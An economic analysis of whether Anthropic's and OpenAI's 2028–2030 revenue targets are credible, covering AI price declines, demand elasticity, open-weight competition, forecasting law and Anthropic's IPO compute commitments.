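Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing fourfold a year. Revenue that quarter was about $17 billion. At that growth rate, spending would pass $500 billion a year by mid-2028, more than twice the revenue target. Unless spending growth slows sharply, Anthropic will either need far more revenue than it has projected or run very large losses.

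**Spending beyond software.** If the world's software developers earn $1.5 trillion a year, AI that did all their current work at a fifth of the price would bring in only $300 billion. Customers may also order a lot of new software, but AI revenue in the trillions would almost certainly require heavy spending in fields such as law, finance, administration and customer service. One in five American workers already says AI does work they used to hand to a colleague or contractor. But Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work in November 2026, and none met the standard it sets for an employee.

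## Testing the targets against powerful AI that earns its developers little

Anthropic and OpenAI could miss their targets even if AI became extremely capable. Competition might push the price of AI work so low that nobody earned much from it. Other companies might keep most of the value, or the labs might not sell their best models at all.

### Falling prices

The price of a given level of AI performance falls about 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), which tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the small model GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question. Prices fall about 75-fold a year when a score is new and 4.7-fold a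 year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up.

If the price falls tenfold, customers must use more than ten times as much AI for revenue to rise. With a constant price elasticity of size e,

change in revenue = (old price ÷ new price)^(e − 1)

| Price elasticity | Usage after a tenfold price cut | Revenue after a tenfold price cut |
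|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 0.3 times |
| 1 | 10 times | Unchanged |
| 1.2 | 16 times | 1.6 times |
| 1.4 | 25 times | 2.5 times |
| 2 | 100 times | 10 times |

Anthropic's revenue has to grow about 2.5-fold from its October 2026 run rate to reach $200 billion in mid-2028. If its prices fell tenfold over those 20 months, usage would have to rise 25-fold, which requires a price elasticity of demand of about 1.4. If prices fell 13-fold a year, usage would have to rise almost 180-fold.

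However, the 13-fold figure applies to a fixed level of performance, and customers keep moving to better models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) finds that the price of GPT-4-level performance fell about 1,000-fold in two years, while the average price customers paid per token in 2025 hardly changed. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that a given level of performance gets 5 to 10 times cheaper each year, but that running the newest models gets 3 to 18 times more expensive. Anthropic's price cuts between the second and third quarters of 2026 averaged only about 3%. A lab whose models stopped improving would face a decline much closer to the full 13-fold.

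### How much demand responds

Optimists often appeal to the Jevons paradox, in which total use of a resource rises after it becomes cheaper to use. Data from OpenRouter, an AI model marketplace, supported this argument for most of 2026. Between the weeks of January 5 and November 16, paid token use rose 44-fold and the average price fell 83%, so spending rose 7.6-fold, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026).

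Customers' response to price cuts has since weakened. OpenRouter's measure of price elasticity fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth, and in the latest four-week comparison, token use rose 39% but spending didn't grow. Flat spending means an elasticity of about 1. *Chart of the Day* (Kedrosky, 2026) describes the elasticity as approaching zero, which seems wrong, because at zero customers would use no more AI after a price cut and their spending would fall along with the price. Even an elasticity of about 1 would leave the labs far short of their targets if prices kept falling and nothing else raised demand.

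These figures also mix the effect of lower prices with that of better models and new customers. A cleaner test came in July, when OpenRouter offered discounts on two new OpenAI models just before OpenAI cut its own prices. The price of GPT-5.6 Luna fell 90% in total, and that of the mid-range Terra fell 60%. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that token use rose 13.8-fold for Luna and 5.6-fold for Terra. Spending therefore rose about 1.4-fold on Luna and 2.2-fold on Terra.

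About three quarters of the market share that the two models gained came from other companies. A lab can raise its own revenue by cutting prices to take share, but if every lab cut prices at once, none of them would gain share. If three quarters of Luna's extra use replaced use of competitors' models, a 90% price cut across the industry would raise use only about 4.2-fold, and spending would fall by more than half. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because most competitors' token use kept rising during the discounts.

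Both models were also less than three weeks old when the discounts began. After the discounts ended and their prices doubled, average use over the next six days was another 38% higher. Part of the growth therefore came from something other than price, so these numbers probably overstate the elasticity.

Demirer and colleagues use daily price differences between companies that host the same model, and find a short-run elasticity just above 1. Demand should respond more over several years, because companies can build new products around cheap AI, but it should respond weakly wherever people have to check the results. Suppose a coding task costs $20 in tokens and $100 of an engineer's time for checking. If tokens become 13 times cheaper, the total falls from $120 to about $102, or 15%. Even if customers order 40% more of these tasks, the lab's revenue from them falls by almost 90%. Revenue would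 fall less if the new models also made fewer mistakes, so that engineers spent less time checking.

### Competition from open-weight models

Much of the pressure on prices comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model so that anyone can run it. Many companies can sell access to the same model, which pushes its price toward the cost of computing. Demirer and colleagues find that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with the same benchmark scores. Even so, open models' share of tokens on OpenRouter rose only from 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December.

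Models that process 25% of tokens at a tenth of the price receive only about 3% of spending. The combined token share of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on OpenRouter fell from 72% to 33%, but if every other model cost a tenth as much, the three companies would still receive 83% of the spending. Many customers evidently pay far more for closed models than the models' benchmark scores would justify, perhaps because benchmarks miss differences in quality or because customers value privacy and support.

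This premium may be harder to defend now. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to publish its weights within two weeks. Willison (2026) reports that it scored 55 on an index of capabilities, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both at 53. It was the first model with open or soon-to-be-open weights to score that well against the best closed models. Its price per token was half that of Opus 5.5 and a fifth that of Fable 5.1.

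Closed labs have already cut prices in response to such competition. OpenAI reduced Luna's list price by 80% three weeks after launch. Without the cut, Luna would have been worse value than the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026). OpenAI said it could afford the reduction partly because its stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had found ways to run the models more efficiently, as Willison noted. An advance in AI thus lowered the price customers paid, and it could have reduced OpenAI's revenue if they hadn't used Luna so much more.

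The best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. A lab therefore can't count on charging high prices for any particular ability for long. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, considers the threat smaller than it looks, because the frontier labs' own models are also getting cheaper at any given level of performance. That helps the labs keep customers but still leaves them with less revenue for the same work.

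### Value that goes to other companies and to users

Chip makers and cloud companies can take most of what customers spend on AI without reducing the labs' revenue, because revenue is counted before the labs subtract what they pay these suppliers. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple the 2025 amount, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. That is roughly $1.40 for every dollar of revenue OpenAI expects in 2026, so the company could meet its revenue target and still lose money. Much of this spending goes to the makers of chips and servers, since servers account for 60% of the cost of owning a large AI data center, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

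Application companies can reduce the labs' revenue by switching to cheaper open models. If Cursor moved all its work to an open model at a tenth of the price, its spending on models would fall from $60 to $6 of every $100 it collects, and the labs would get none of it. Alex Brunicki, a venture capitalist whom Nolan interviewed, expects Anthropic to face this kind of pressure as more companies adopt industry-specific models built on cheaper open systems.

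Users keep some of the value too, often without paying. Google uses Gemini 4 Hydrogen in its free chatbot and its search engine's AI features. Competition from free products limits what OpenAI can charge ordinary users, however useful its models become. The effect on Anthropic is smaller because it sells mainly to businesses.

### Baumol's argument

Even a monopolist could earn little from AI that made its output extremely cheap. The economist William Baumol argued in the 1960s that activities whose productivity hardly improves tend to take a growing share of spending. A string quartet needs as many players as it did two centuries ago, but their pay has to keep up with wages elsewhere, so concerts become expensive compared with factory goods. *Jevons or Bust*, from the newsletter of the venture capital firm a16z, gives the modern example of air conditioners, which are cheap to buy but expensive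 to repair.

Whether the automated sector shrinks as a share of spending depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If a kind of work makes up a share a of all spending and its price falls to a fraction p of the old level,

new share of spending = a × p^(1−σ) ÷ (a × p^(1−σ) + 1 − a)

Remote work costs about $20 trillion a year, or a sixth of the world economy. The next table covers a scenario in which AI does all of this work, buyers order more of it as its price falls, and total spending across the economy stays at $120 trillion.

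| Price compared with human labor | AI revenue if σ = 0.25 | AI revenue if σ = 0.5 | AI revenue if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | $4.1 trillion | $7.1 trillion | $20 trillion |
| One hundredth | $750 billion | $2.4 trillion | $20 trillion |
| One thousandth | $130 billion | $750 billion | $20 trillion |

With σ at 0.5 and a price one thousandth of the human level, AI that did all the world's remote work would bring in $750 billion for the whole industry. That is only about 30% more than the $580 billion market implied by the labs' 2028 targets. With σ at 0.25, it would bring in much less than the targets imply. If the price fell 13-fold a year, it would drop from the human level to a thousandth of that in less than three years.

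This is unlikely to happen by 2028. AI does only around 1% of American work, so customers can give it more for some time before they run out of tasks. A shortage of chips would also keep prices up. Baumol's argument matters more for the 2030s, when AI could be doing most remote work and revenue might stop growing or fall while capability kept improving.

### Capability that the labs don't sell

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, citing a leap in hacking ability, and gave it only to selected organizations to help secure their software. An outside review, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. According to the company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), its safeguards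 passed some requests to a weaker model.

The restriction had no obvious effect on revenue. Anthropic's run rate rose from roughly $30 billion at the end of March to $47 billion in May, while its best model was not generally available. The delay was short, though, and customers were still adopting Anthropic's earlier coding agents. A lab that withheld its best models for two years would probably lose many customers to competitors.

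Limited access can also be profitable. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, suggests that companies and institutions might pay high prices for early access to sensitive abilities such as automated cyber defense.

A lab may also prefer to use its best AI itself. In Dean's forecast, the leading lab moves computing power toward research during 2027, until only about 20% of it serves customers. If Anthropic cut the share serving customers from half to 20% and prices stayed the same, its revenue would be 60% lower, or $80 billion instead of $200 billion. Scarcity might push prices up and offset some of the loss. Internal use may already be growing. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes OpenAI's own spending on AI coding as soaring. Internal use can speed up research a great deal without appearing in sales.

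Governments or agreements among labs could also limit what the labs sell. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to restrict general-purpose models' access to the EU market, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). In November, Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

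A limit on capability would not stop existing AI from spreading, so revenue could keep growing for years. But it would increase price competition. If every leading lab had to stop at the same level, customers would have less reason to prefer one model over another, and open models could catch up unless the limit applied to them too. The labs' combined revenue might then fall short of $350 billion even though their models were already capable enough to generate it.

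### Revenue in the AI 2027 scenario

AI 2027 describes a takeoff so fast that revenue has little time to grow. In Dean's forecast, by the end of 2027 the leading lab can use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. Its revenue that year is $140 billion, about 0.1% of world output.

| Year | Leading lab in Dean's forecast | Anthropic |
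|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $14 billion | Less than $5 billion |
| 2026 | $45 billion | About $50 billion, if the fourth quarter matches the third |
| 2027 | $140 billion | About $116 billion, if it is on course for its target |
| 2028 | No forecast | $200 billion |

The fictional lab builds superintelligence in a year when it earns less than Anthropic plans to earn in 2028. At a relative price of 0.2, Anthropic could meet that target with AI that does at most 3.5% of knowledge work in rich countries. The fictional lab's revenue lags its AI's capability mostly because the AI improves sharply within months, while most employers would need longer to reorganize around it. If the lab's revenue tripled again, it would reach about $420 billion in 2028, but the lab could instead keep using its computing power for research.

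Dean's revenue figures are rough. The forecast extends OpenAI's revenue from 2023 and 2024 and assumes that agents attract high-paying customers. It puts the leading lab's run rate at $50 billion at the end of 2026, and the scenario puts it at $100 billion by mid-2027. Steady growth at that pace would bring in only about $108 billion in 2027, so growth would have to accelerate further late in the year for revenue to reach $140 billion.

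FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* (2025) shows how a lab could reach the mid-2027 figure. In its projection, agents bring in $62.6 billion of annualized revenue, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, while consumer products bring in $14.5 billion and business assistants $17.4 billion. FutureSearch was right that agents would become a huge business, but it expected little growth from selling direct access to models. Those sales now make up most of Anthropic's revenue, partly because customers pay for so much of their agents' work by the token.

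### Why revenue has risen anyway

Labs have so far replaced their models before competition eliminated the premium for the best ones. OpenRouter found that users' costs rose by 49% to 92% when they switched from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, even though the new model often produced shorter answers. Anthropic charges 80 times as much per token for Claude Fable 5.2 as for its small model, Claude Haiku 5.5. Google scheduled the prices of its two strongest Gemini 4 models to double on December 1, 2026, after an introductory period.

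*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds the same split across the market. Token prices halve about every 13 months for the cheapest models and every 19 months for mid-range ones, both faster than the two-year pace of Moore's law for computer chips. Prices at the top of the market don't fall faster than Moore's law. Customers who use AI for difficult, expensive work may care more about avoiding mistakes than about saving money on tokens.

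But the premium has limits. Anthropic and OpenAI each cut the price of their top models by 20% in November. Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored the same on the capability index, but running its tests cost $13,129 with Fable and $2,407 with Argon. Demirer and colleagues find that most tokens go to models well below the frontier, because customers use the strongest models for programming and cheaper ones for work such as translation. More customers may divide their work this way as cheap models become good enough.

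The labs' 2028 targets therefore depend on new models opening up valuable work faster than older abilities become cheap. That has happened every year since 2023, including 2026 despite the price cuts. Price competition is more likely to slow revenue growth before 2028 than to stop it.

### What a missed target would show

A missed target alone would be weak evidence that AI had stopped improving. The other data for the same period would help to explain it:

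| Reason for the miss | What should accompany it | What it implies about capability |
|---|---|---|
| Models stopped improving | Flat scores on new tests; little growth in difficult work | Lower than expected |
| Price competition | Rapidly growing usage; falling prices and profit margins | Could be as high as expected, or higher |
| Customers adopt AI slowly | Good results at a few firms, but little use elsewhere | Little |
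| The lab keeps AI for itself | More computing power for research; delayed releases | Could be much higher than its products suggest |
| A legal or agreed limit | Models that passed tests but never went on sale | High enough to worry regulators or the labs |
| A competitor won the customers | Strong revenue at other labs | Little about AI as a whole |

OpenAI's flat run rate in autumn 2026 could fit the last row, since Anthropic kept growing. If both labs missed their targets by a wide margin and other sellers did no better, competition between the two would be a less plausible explanation.

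Suppose a reader thinks fast and slow AI progress by 2028 are equally likely, and that Anthropic has a 40% chance of missing its target if progress is fast and an 80% chance if it is slow. A miss would then lower the reader's probability of fast progress from 50% to 33%. But suppose Anthropic misses its target while customers use 50 times as much AI as in 2026, and that this combination has a 30% chance under fast progress and a 10% chance under slow progress. The reader's probability of fast progress would then rise from 50% to 75%.

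## Judging whether a target is what the lab believes

Revenue of $150 billion in 2028 would be excellent for Anthropic if $200 billion was its best case, but disappointing if it expected $200 billion. Labs rarely say which they mean. A figure given to investors could be any of four types of target, each needing a different discount. The probabilities and discounts here are rough judgments.

| Kind of figure | Chance the lab gives it | How to use it |
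|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 50% | Take it as it stands, then adjust for the lab's record |
| Internal goal, set to stretch staff | Perhaps 25–40% | Reduce it by 10–30% |
| Best case | Perhaps 10% | Divide by about 2 for a date three years away |
| Sales pitch | None | Treat it as a ceiling |

Dividing a best case by 2 to estimate the median assumes a 10% chance that revenue three years ahead will be more than double the median. On that assumption, Anthropic's November 2025 best case of $70 billion for 2028 implies a median of about $35 billion. If the later $200 billion target is a median, the company's real expectations rose almost sixfold in nine months.

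The $200 billion looks more like a median forecast than a best case, because bankers used it to price shares for investors who could check it within two years. Wang's report gives the date as 2028, but *Anthropic wants investors to believe its 'total addressable market' is worth $30 trillion* (Nolan, 2026) describes $200 billion as an ambition for the end of the decade. Reaching it by mid-2028 would take growth of 72% a year from October's run rate, compared with 28% for mid-2030. Wang's report is probably more accurate, because it gives a specific year and explains how bankers used the figure.

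### Reasons to aim high or low

A higher revenue forecast raises a lab's share price. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) puts the valuation Anthropic was seeking in October at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. At the top of that range, investors would pay ten times forecast 2028 revenue. If they had expected that revenue to be $220 billion and paid the same multiple, the company would have been worth $2.2 trillion, and it could have raised its $81.3 billion by selling 3.7% of itself instead of 4.1%. That difference is worth about $7 billion to the existing shareholders. High targets also help a lab to recruit staff who take part of their pay in shares, and to persuade suppliers to build data centers for it.

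The pressure to set targets low grows once a company is public. Investors usually sell when a company misses its own forecast, so managers like to publish numbers they expect to beat. Anthropic faced this problem even before it listed. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) cites a Reuters report that some people at an October investor meeting were disappointed by the company's slowing growth.

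Anthropic's 2028 projection became public three months before the offering, when the company wanted a high price but would soon have to report its results every quarter. OpenAI has less pressure to keep its 2030 targets realistic because it is still private, needs a lot more money, and has time to revise the targets several times before anyone can check them.

### What US law requires

American companies don't have to forecast their revenue, but any forecast they give must not mislead investors. People who buy shares in a private company can sue for fraud under Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They have to show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly, so an honest forecast that turns out badly wrong isn't fraud.

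The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives listed companies extra protection. Investors generally can't win a private lawsuit over a forecast if the company labeled it as forward-looking and attached meaningful warnings, or if the investors can't prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false.

This protection doesn't cover initial public offerings. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue over a materially misleading registration statement without proving intent to deceive, and the company has almost no defense. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a company can be liable under this section for stating an opinion it doesn't sincerely hold, or for leaving out facts about the basis of the opinion that a reasonable investor would need. SEC rules allow a forecast in a prospectus if it is made in good faith and has a reasonable basis, but few American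 companies take the risk.

Forecasts therefore reach investors in other ways. Since 2019, an SEC rule has let any company discuss a possible offering privately with large institutions, and bank analysts build their own forecasts partly from what managers tell them. A company can still be liable for misleading people in these conversations, but not under Section 11, which covers only the registration statement. Companies say much less in public. When Anthropic confidentially submitted its draft prospectus in June 2026, its public notice ran two short paragraphs and gave no price or number of shares.

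Since Anthropic listed, the 1995 act has protected most of its forecasts, and another SEC rule, Regulation FD, has barred it from giving important information only to selected investors. If it sets a new long-range target for its shareholders, it will have to disclose it publicly. OpenAI can still show its plans to a few investors at a time, so outsiders will keep learning about them from leaks.

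### What Anthropic's prospectus predicts

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus apparently contains no revenue forecast, so Cape Fear Advisors constructed its own from past quarters. It expects about $82 billion of revenue in 2027 if the third quarter's slowdown continues, but every growth rate it measured from the filing gives $193 billion or more. With $193 billion, Anthropic would almost meet its 2028 target a year early, while with $82 billion it would have to multiply its revenue by 2.4 in 2028 to reach the target.

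Anthropic does say in its risk factors that it expects its costs to rise and its losses to continue, as Nolan reports. A reader who discounts optimistic targets should also discount these warnings, even if they sound as though the company doubts its own plan. The risk factors run to about 94 pages because a company protects itself by warning of too much. And by Anthropic's adjusted measure, which leaves out pay in shares and some other costs, it had already made an operating profit of $1.6 billion in the first half of 2026, and its operations had brought in $3.9 billion of cash.

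### The $30 trillion market

Anthropic's largest figure is its estimated total addressable market, the yearly revenue a company would have if it won every possible sale in its market. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2026 that Anthropic would probably tell investors this market was worth more than $30 trillion. The figure was part of Anthropic's case for a high valuation and continued heavy spending on infrastructure, according to *Anthropic prepares IPO pitch centered on a $30 trillion AI market* (Chang, 2026).

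Anthropic based its estimate on the value of human labor, counting all the work that AI models could do, whereas most software companies would start from what customers spend on software. It had not published its method by mid-September (陆, 2026, *硅谷观察｜Anthropic的30万亿美元叙事*).

Anthropic's prospectus then used an even larger figure, more than $40 trillion, for the world's knowledge work. Cape Fear Advisors report that a note on method defines this as "global knowledge workers' wages", though it looks too high to measure only pay. The company no longer presents the sum as revenue it might earn, and writes more cautiously of the potential to make these workers "meaningfully more productive". Prospectuses usually also estimate how much of a market the company can serve and how much it can realistically win, but Anthropic's includes neither estimate.

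Fred Hickey, an investment newsletter editor, called the $30 trillion absurd because the whole US economy produces $32.5 trillion a year. That comparison is a little unfair, since Anthropic sells worldwide and the world economy is almost four times as large. A better objection is that the figure doesn't account for the capture rate. In 陆's example, AI cuts the cost of a task from $100 to $60, and the model developer ends up with less than $10. A developer that collected a tenth of the old labor cost everywhere would earn $3 trillion, and only after AI had taken over all the work.

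Anthropic's $200 billion target is 0.67% of $30 trillion. Founders often argue that they need only 1% of a huge market, which makes a plan sound modest. Splitting the percentage into its parts shows why that's misleading:

$30 trillion × share of the work AI does × relative price × Anthropic's share of AI sales = revenue

$30 trillion × 10% × 0.2 × ⅓ = $200 billion

Under these assumptions, AI has to do 10% of all the work in the market for Anthropic to earn two thirds of 1% of the market's value. If only 70% of the revenue pays for work that people would otherwise have done, that 10% falls to 7%, which is still a lot to automate by 2028.

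Other companies have made similar claims before going public. Uber put its market at $6 trillion in 2019 by counting every mile people travel in private cars and on public transport. Its revenue in 2024 was about $44 billion, or 0.7% of that, nearly the same fraction Anthropic hopes to reach in 2028. SpaceX claimed a $28.5 trillion market before it listed in June 2026, and its shares had fallen by late August, according to Dina. WeWork cited a $3 trillion market for an offering it had to abandon. These companies fared so differently that the size of the claimed market didn't help predict how they would do.

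The venture capitalist Alex Brunicki told Nolan that professional investors will treat the $30 trillion as a kind of mission statement, build their own cash-flow models, and pay more attention to the $200 billion. He thinks individual investors are more likely to take the $30 trillion literally.

### Has the lab committed money?

A wrong forecast may cost a lab some credibility, but a wrong order for computing power can bankrupt it. If the people running a lab act in their own interest, they will sign a risky contract only if

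chance of success > L ÷ (G + L)

where G is what they gain if the revenue arrives and L is what they lose if it doesn't. If G is $200 billion and L is $100 billion, they must think the chance is better than one in three. For a mere statement, L is close to zero, so a lab might make it while giving it hardly any chance. This is why commitments are stronger evidence than statements. Even so, a contract reveals only a minimum probability, which can be well below 50%.

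Anthropic's draft prospectus listed at least $518 billion of computing commitments. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, gives the breakdown:

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic get out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom-related equipment leases | $161.2 billion | Not stated | Only if there is a default |
| Google | At least $111.1 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | No, it must pay for any shortfall |
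| Amazon | $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | No, on similar terms |
| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion | Through 2029 | Mostly, with 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Microsoft |
| AMD | Over $20 billion | Not stated | Not stated |

The four commitments Anthropic can't easily escape total $414 billion, or 80% of the total. Most of its customers have made no similar commitment to Anthropic. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that many pay only for what they use, and that the five largest provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic would owe most of this money even if those customers left.

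To check whether these contracts make sense only if Anthropic reaches $200 billion, we can estimate the corresponding revenue by spreading the payments over seven years and using Amodei's example of a lab that earns $1.50 for every dollar it spends on computing.

| Commitments counted | Total | Average per year | Matching revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft prospectus, hard to cancel | $414 billion | $59 billion | $89 billion |
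| Draft prospectus, all computing | $518 billion | $74 billion | $111 billion |
| Public prospectus, computing (Fried) | $637 billion | $91 billion | $137 billion |
| All purchase commitments and leases | $901 billion | $129 billion | $193 billion |

Only the broadest total of Anthropic's commitments, $901 billion, requires revenue close to the target of $200 billion in 2028. Anthropic could almost support the hard-to-cancel contracts in the draft with its October run rate of $81 billion. Those contracts show that it expects to remain at least this large for many years, but they don't require revenue to grow another 2.5-fold by 2028. The full $901 billion comes to $129 billion a year, which would require much more revenue than Anthropic has today. But the company could pay that even if its revenue fell slightly short of $200 billion or reached it a few years late.

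The calculation is crude, because payments probably rise over time and Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more computing power than it has ordered. Readers of the prospectus also disagree about the total computing commitments. Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion, while Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, warns of a "$441 billion asterisk". Some of these totals probably leave out leases or deals that Anthropic can cancel. The agreement with SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has grown to as much as $120.5 billion, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice, so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic expects in 2029.

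OpenAI plans to spend even more relative to its revenue. *Investițiile uriașe ale OpenAI* (Dumitrescu, 2026) reports that the company expects to spend $856 billion on infrastructure by 2030. In its July presentation, OpenAI forecast total revenue of about $840 billion for 2026 to 2030, so if the two figures cover the same years, infrastructure spending alone would slightly exceed revenue. If revenue came in 20% below plan, OpenAI would have to find another $168 billion or cut its spending. But it can cut any spending it hasn't contracted for, so a spending plan is weaker evidence of what OpenAI believes than a contract. The plan is also partly the same evidence as the revenue target, since a company usually draws up both together.

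### Who loses if the target fails

The minimum probability falls when other people bear some of the loss. Suppose new shareholders and suppliers would absorb three quarters of the $100 billion loss in the earlier example, while the decision-makers would still gain $200 billion from success. They would sign if they thought the chance of success was better than 11%.

Outside investors bear most of the risk of Anthropic's spending. Mowshowitz calculates that the company had raised $141 billion before the offering and still had about $131 billion of it. The offering added $81.3 billion, bringing its cash to roughly $210 billion, about half of the $414 billion in spending it can't easily cancel. If revenue falls short, this cash will go to suppliers first. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares in the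 offering for individual investors, so some of the cash came from ordinary savers.

Earlier investors face much less risk of a loss. Cape Fear Advisors estimate that at a valuation of $2 trillion, these investors' shares would be worth about 17.5 times what they paid, so the price could fall by 94% before they lost any of their original money. For new buyers at that valuation, 71% to 77% of the price would be for growth that hasn't yet appeared in revenue. *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026) argues that Anthropic's spending commitments make such a price hard to justify.

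Anthropic's co-founders would lose a great deal on paper if the shares collapsed, which is a good reason to think they take the plan seriously. But their control doesn't depend on how much they own. According to the prospectus, a special class of stock gives them 50.1% of the votes on most matters but no claim on profits.

Suppliers could be left with idle data centers if Anthropic failed to pay, so their willingness to sign contracts is some evidence that they believe in its prospects. That evidence is weaker because several of them also have a financial interest in the company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all investors in Anthropic, and AMD has agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock while selling it more than $20 billion of computing capacity. A supplier may accept a risky contract because the announcement raises the value of its stake. While chips are scarce, it can also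 expect to rent the capacity to someone else if Anthropic doesn't pay.

### Do internal and investor figures agree?

If the target a lab gives investors differs from the one it budgets for, the investor target is a sales pitch. Outsiders rarely see both numbers, but OpenAI's shortfall in autumn 2026 allows a rough comparison. In October the company told investors to expect a run rate of at least $70 billion by the end of the year. Steady growth toward that target from $50 billion at the end of September would have brought the run rate to about $63 billion by the end of November. The actual run rate was about $50 billion, roughly 20% below internal expectations, which implies that the company had also expected about $63 billion internally.

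OpenAI seems to have given investors the same forecast it used itself, though that forecast turned out to be wrong. The evidence is one comparison over three months, based on rounded figures from leaks. It also doesn't show whether anyone at OpenAI runs the company on the assumption that revenue will reach $350 billion in 2030.

No internal revenue forecast from Anthropic is public. The closest substitute is the computing capacity Anthropic has arranged for mid-2028, which is about what it would need to earn $200 billion.

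### Were earlier targets met?

A lab whose targets are true medians should beat about half of them. Anthropic has beaten its recent targets by so much that they look too cautious. The Information reported that earlier in 2026 Anthropic raised its revenue forecast to as much as $18 billion for that year and $55 billion for 2027. It then took in $33.2 billion in nine months. Beating this forecast isn't independent of beating the November 2025 plan, because both were for 2026 and the same boom in coding agents pushed revenue above them.

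When Anthropic raised that revenue forecast, it also delayed the date it expected to reach positive cash flow by a year, to 2028, because costs were growing faster than sales. A company that only wanted to impress investors would have had little reason to include the delay. Anthropic's operating cash flow was already positive in the first half of 2026, although the forecast may have counted equipment spending, which operating cash flow excludes.

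In April 2025 Battelle called OpenAI's projection of $129 billion in revenue for 2029 "fantasy", because it required revenue to more than double every year for five years. Google's revenue had grown about 70% a year over a comparable period, and Facebook's nearly 50%. OpenAI's revenue is now expected to grow from under $4 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2026, about tripling each year. After that, it would need to grow only 54% a year to meet the 2029 projection.

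But OpenAI replaced that target with much higher ones before meeting it, and its latest results have fallen short. Anthropic's projection is best read as roughly a median, whereas OpenAI's for 2030 is closer to an internal goal. If OpenAI's 2030 revenue is 20% below plan, as its run rate was in November, it will be $280 billion, the amount OpenAI was projecting in February.
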